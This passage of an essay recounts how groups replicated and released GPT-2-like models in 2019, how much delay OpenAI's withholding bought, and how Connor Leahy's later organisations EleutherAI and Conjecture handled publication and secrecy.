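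In a comment under his essay, Leahy agreed that the decision was "mostly symbolic" and said he meant it to signal good-faith cooperation. He expected someone to eventually succeed where he had failed, and he wanted cooperation to be the default before then. But he denied that he had decided against releasing the model because it had failed. When he learned how weak it was, he thought he might as well release it, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied. He was tempted to "dump it, apologize and let history take its course". He also pointed out that he had linked to the bad results in the essay's first paragraph.

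The commenter also suspected that attention from high-status people had made Leahy more receptive, and thought he might have released the model out of spite if the same arguments had come with insults. The defender pointed out that a friendly, hour-long call with OpenAI, a famous laboratory, had not changed Leahy's decision. Leahy had also replied seriously to sarcastic comments from strangers.

This is good evidence against the idea that flattery alone persuaded him. Status may still have mattered, because Leahy had distrusted OpenAI and admired MIRI, so the better argument also came from the person he was readier to believe. Leahy gave OpenAI's openness much of the credit for what he had learned. Respect probably made him willing to listen, while the argument about norms gave him a reason to withhold his model regardless of its quality.

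Leahy kept the weights private until OpenAI released its own 1.5B model on 5 November 2019. The request for caution no longer applied, so he put his copy online too, describing it in the README as "inferior".

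## What other groups did with their copies, and how the case was used later

Leahy's copy was one of several. In August 2019, OpenAI counted more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In OpenAI's longer report, Solaiman and colleagues gave no total but described six groups with similar models, including Leahy. Nvidia had also trained a much larger model.

| Group | Model | What it published in 2019 | What it held back |
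|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover | Training code, smaller models and detectors in May; largest model in September | Largest model, for about four months |
| Hugging Face | Its own version of GPT-2 | A chatbot demonstration in May | Larger models, until OpenAI released its own |
| AI21 | HAIM | A 345M version in August | Larger versions |
| Nvidia | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | Training code in August | Weights |
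| Two students at Brown University | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Weights and training text in August | No weights |
| Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters | Weights in September | No weights |

Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from Toby Shevlane, who interviewed Leahy and 41 others for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. Shevlane points out that Grover, CTRL, the Brown copy and Leahy's copy all ran on Google's cloud, and that Google had a commercial interest in attracting such projects. Nvidia built Megatron to run on its own graphics processors.

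### Grover

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory, started Grover in April 2019 and published it in late May. They trained it on news articles along with details such as the headline and web address. A user could supply a headline and an address and get a matching article, which made Grover easier to steer than GPT-2. In the team's tests, people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

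The team followed OpenAI in keeping the largest model off the internet, but it was more open in other ways. It published the training code, which OpenAI had withheld, and detectors of every size. Researchers who wanted the largest model could email Zellers. He told Shevlane that he searched Google for the sender's name and that an academic address helped. This was much faster than OpenAI's long negotiations with each of its four partners, but an impostor could have got past it. Shevlane also wondered whether an attacker could recover the text generator from the published detector, which was adapted from it.

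Zellers thought "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because defenders could not prepare for a model they could not study. His team's largest model detected Grover's own articles with 92% accuracy, which he considered a good enough defence for the time being. He held the model back mainly to avoid upsetting colleagues who thought it dangerous. He released it to everyone in September, after others had published similar models.

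OpenAI's later work weakened part of this argument. Solaiman and colleagues built their 95% detector from RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, and found that it worked better than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Training such a detector required a lot of GPT-2's output but not its weights, and OpenAI had published sample outputs in May. The Middlebury team found that Grover's detector missed most of the text from GPT-2 models fine-tuned on extremist writing. But it almost never mistook human writing for machine text, so a few flagged texts from one account would still be good reason to suspect it.

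### The Brown University copy

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the weights of their Brown University model, OpenGPT-2, on 22 August 2019. Two days earlier, OpenAI had released its 774M-parameter model and noted that nobody had yet published a 1,558M one. On most perplexity tests, OpenGPT-2 was slightly worse than OpenAI's 1,558M model and better than its 774M model. It was the first publicly downloadable model to perform nearly as well as the one OpenAI was withholding.

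The students first applied for free computing through the TFRC website, without success. They then found someone at Brown who knew the head of the programme, and got about $500,000 worth of computing power. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they wasted most of it. They trained ten models, changing the dataset or some other part of the method each time, and the first was the best.

Their announcement originally gave the $500,000 figure. A reader objected that "you can too", a phrase from the title, applied only to people with half a million dollars to spare. The students removed the figure because they thought it was misleading. The post now puts the cost of training the model once at about $50,000. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. He also said they could have found the computing power elsewhere, for example from a friend at a start-up with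 unused Google credits.

Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing their copy. The first was that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, but two master's students with no experience of language models had copied it, so many others could too, including people with bad intentions. The second was that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. They cited Grover as evidence for this.

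The first argument shows that OpenAI could not keep the capability from a determined group for long, but it does not show that withholding was useless, because far more people can download a model than can train one. From 22 August, a spammer with only an internet connection could get a model this good, which had previously taken computing power, programming skill and several weeks. Copying was also less dependable than the students' success suggests, since they had Grover's tested settings and enough computing power for ten attempts. Leahy also had free chips and used OpenAI's code for the model, but he had to work out the training settings himself, and his model was worse than 117M.

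OpenAI largely accepted the underlying point. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, since motivated people could replicate it whatever OpenAI did. Replicating it has also become much cheaper. Andrej Karpathy's training run in January 2026 cost $73, less than a hundredth of Gokaslan's low estimate.

Gokaslan and Cohen emailed the GPT-2 paper's authors several times with technical questions and got no reply. They did not tell OpenAI's policy team that they planned to publish. Leahy had announced his plans publicly and got a call with that team within a day. OpenAI therefore never had the chance to give the Brown students the arguments it had given Leahy, though they might not have accepted them.

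TFRC asked for a quiet release, which Gokaslan said was a reaction to the publicity Leahy had drawn in June. *Wired* still covered the release. The students thanked TFRC in their post and added that its support did not mean it endorsed their views.

### Salesforce publishes CTRL

A month later, researchers at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2. Users could choose its writing style with a short code, such as one for posts on Reddit's conspiracy-theory forum. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 would be of little use to propagandists because it was so hard to control, and CTRL reduced that difficulty.

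Salesforce's researchers argued that publishing their model would let others check their results and give defenders the tools they needed. They also thought voluntary restraint by scientists was not enough to govern misuse. They asked users not to promote violence, hatred or environmental destruction with the model, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force.

Salesforce had discussed the release of CTRL beforehand with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where companies and other organisations discuss how to develop AI responsibly. Solaiman and colleagues listed CTRL among the early trials of the review processes that the Partnership was developing with OpenAI. Salesforce had done much of what advocates of a publication norm wanted from researchers, and it still decided to publish. It did not consult OpenAI's policy team, so the groups that might have agreed on a common release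 date never discussed one.

### Why companies found it easier to wait

Several other companies held off on releasing models. Hugging Face, a start-up then building a chatbot, was publicly committed to open-source AI, but in May 2019 it promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway.

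AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's timetable out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". This was close to what Leahy had hoped for when he changed his mind, since AI21 deferred to another laboratory's concern despite disagreeing with it.

Nvidia's reasons were probably more commercial. An OpenAI employee said Nvidia kept Megatron's weights private to avoid bad publicity. Nvidia sells the processors that such models run on, so it gains more when customers can easily train their own models than when it gives them a finished one. Publishing only the code served that interest. The code included much of the difficult engineering, and Gokaslan said that with it and enough money, a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2.

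The caution spread to the largest laboratories. Facebook researchers working with Harvard kept a 1.4-billion-parameter model private in June 2019. Early in 2020, Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, and Microsoft withheld those of a 17-billion-parameter language model. Some of these restrictions were easy to get around. Microsoft released another chatbot without the short piece of code that turns its calculations into text, but other people had written replacements, and one of the model's creators linked to them.

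Shevlane attributes the difference between companies and universities partly to authority. Corporate laboratories usually review papers internally, and their managers can stop a paper, which universities can rarely do. A European doctoral student who spoke to Shevlane imagined a company telling a researcher on $200,000 a year that following its norms was "the least you can do".

Companies also employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff whose job is to consider such risks. OpenAI's policy team knew its counterparts at other companies and could contact them. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss harmful uses of research. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check for such uses before publishing, but one senior manager left wanting to add a check to a review process the manager had recently designed.

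OpenAI had also made publication riskier for a company's reputation. One of its employees told Shevlane that "we've changed the press dynamics", meaning that a company could no longer count on friendly coverage of a new AI system. A large company has more to lose from bad press than a student like Leahy, who had been attracted partly by the controversy.

A company that uses internal review to keep a dangerous model private can also use it to suppress criticism of itself. In 2020, Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics there, to hold off publishing a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many observers suspected that the company wanted to suppress criticism, and Gebru left over the dispute.

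Not all companies waited. Salesforce published its model, while the Grover team, from a university and a non-profit, held its largest model back for months. The companies that did wait lost little, because keeping weights private protects a product from competitors.

### How much time OpenAI gained

Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to GPT-2 1.5B. The known dates roughly fit this range. An impostor might have persuaded Zellers to send the largest Grover model from late May, three and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. The Brown weights appeared just over six months after the announcement, and CTRL appeared after about seven.

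OpenAI withheld its model for nine months, and a close substitute was publicly available for about the last ten weeks of that time. An OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release it.

The estimate measures how long the public went without a comparable model, which is not quite the same as the delay OpenAI caused. The wait began when OpenAI published a paper showing what a large model could do, and without that example other groups might have taken longer to build one. OpenAI's restraint then kept several companies from publishing models that could have shortened the delay considerably.

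Shevlane calls the result a partial success. He thinks GPT-2's size slowed copying but was not enough to stop students with a corporate sponsor. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, cost at least ten times as much to train. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own computers and never planned to release them in stages. Customers used the model over the internet, which let OpenAI monitor their use and cut off their access.

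### Leahy and EleutherAI

In July 2020, a year after refusing to publish his GPT-2, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. The group, which started as a chat server for volunteers, set out to copy GPT-3 in the open. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative in a 2022 interview that it began as a joke among "bored hackers" during the pandemic. TFRC again supplied the early computing power, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, later provided graphics processors in exchange for help testing them.

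EleutherAI first published the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text for training models. In 2021 it released the weights of GPT-Neo, which had up to 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which had 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022 and was for a time the largest open-source language model, according to the group. All three were much smaller than GPT-3, though Leahy considered GPT-J roughly as good as the second-largest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling.

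EleutherAI defended this work in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy. The argument had three parts:

- **Safety research needs the weights.** To study how a model works internally, researchers have to be able to open it up, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had already been in use without a catastrophe, so models of that size were safe enough to study.
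- **The GPT-3 paper had done most of the damage.** EleutherAI put the share at more than 99%, because the paper showed that simply making a model larger worked. Governments and rich companies could then build their own, and the group thought the most dangerous 1% of users would do nearly all the harm.
- **Withholding models does not protect public debate.** The group called language models a "Photoshop for text" and thought society had to study the problem and develop countermeasures.

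The 99% figure is a guess, and it covers only people who could afford to train a large model. Small-time spammers could not, and published weights helped them most. EleutherAI answered that these spammers did little of the total harm. The research benefit is easier to establish. Training a model costs far more than experimenting on one, so a single group could pay to train a model once and let many academics use it. Leahy told VentureBeat that the falling price of convincing fake content would "not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not".

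In 2019 Leahy had accepted that overriding another laboratory's caution could do harm even if the model was harmless, but EleutherAI was now openly building substitutes for a model that OpenAI kept private. The blog post partly answers this by denying that OpenAI was really being cautious. It compares selling access to a model while claiming to protect the public to "security theatre", since the arrangement costs a large company almost nothing. This was close to what Leahy had suspected before his call with OpenAI in June 2019. If that suspicion was right, there was less of a norm to protect. But a laboratory can profit from a restriction and still be sincerely worried, and the post does not explain how outsiders should tell the difference.

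EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. Leahy also distinguished misuse from the dangers of more advanced AI. In *Connor Leahy on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he accepted that people would use language models for propaganda but did not consider this the main threat. He expected AI to advance so fast that more powerful systems would overtake the existing ones before bad actors had learned to use those on a large scale.

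### Conjecture's secrecy policy

Leahy built his next organisation, Conjecture, around the idea that if rapid progress is the main danger, the information most worth hiding is whatever would speed it up. The company, which he runs, studies how to make AI systems safe, and it expected some of its research to reveal ways of making them more capable. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out how staff must handle such discoveries. The policy covers code and techniques that train networks faster, and even Conjecture's interest in a technique someone else has already published.

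Every project at Conjecture is secret, private or public. Only named people may know about a secret project, while staff may discuss a private one within agreed groups. Conjecture justified these rules with arithmetic that also applies to the groups copying GPT-2. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is about 21%. At 99% each, it is about 74%, and at 90%, about 4%.

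The policy also reversed the terms of Leahy's June 2019 offer, under which he would publish unless someone convinced him not to, and he was the only judge. At Conjecture, any employee could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. A private project could become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, so this check was mostly not yet in place. Leahy also kept much personal power, including the final decision on whether a leak had been deliberate.

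In an online discussion, Leahy explained that EleutherAI had found it hard to contain sensitive findings because anyone could join. He said Conjecture would not publish its models by default but might make exceptions. EleutherAI would continue as before, he said, and had never had a rule of publishing everything.

He repeated that last point to the Open Source Initiative in 2022 and still thought that releasing EleutherAI's models had probably done more good than harm. By then other groups had published models as large as GPT-3. But he also said the group's work had "downstream effects" that "may not have been a good idea", and admitted that he had enjoyed building ever bigger systems. He expected that someone would eventually make a truly dangerous AI system and thought "it would be great if it's not impossible for them to not release that", which was close to the argument that had changed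 his mind in 2019.

Critics of Conjecture later cited the faulty test results from Leahy's GPT-2 copy as a sign of poor attention to detail, and said they had seen little change since. They also said that even a partial copy was impressive for an undergraduate, and gave him credit for admitting the mistake in public. A defender replied that the critics had missed the more important point, that Leahy had listened to an argument and changed course.

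### The case in security and policy

Security specialists took more interest in the Brown copy. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on computer systems, included it in ATLAS, its collection of threats to AI. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, is based on the ATLAS case. It concludes that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have copied GPT-2 and used it for harm before defenders were ready.

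The entry classifies the episode as "model theft", which is misleading. Gokaslan and Cohen read a public paper, collected public web pages and adapted public code. They did not break into OpenAI's computers or take its weights. Better security at OpenAI would not have stopped them, though a less detailed paper might have slowed them. The entry also leaves out Leahy's attempt, which is evidence that someone could follow the same paper and still fail.

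Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's side of the call with Leahy, drew a lesson about government from the case. By 2024 he was at Anthropic, another AI company, and had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models. In the essay that Willison quotes, after admitting that people are bad at timing AI risks, he warned about laws based on such forecasts. He wrote that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give back a power once they have it. OpenAI could correct its misjudgment by publishing its model nine months later, but a mistaken law may last much longer.

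Clark still stood by one recommendation OpenAI made alongside GPT-2 in 2019, which was that governments should track the spread and effects of AI systems and measure how fast their abilities improve. They can do this without predicting when a particular danger will arrive.
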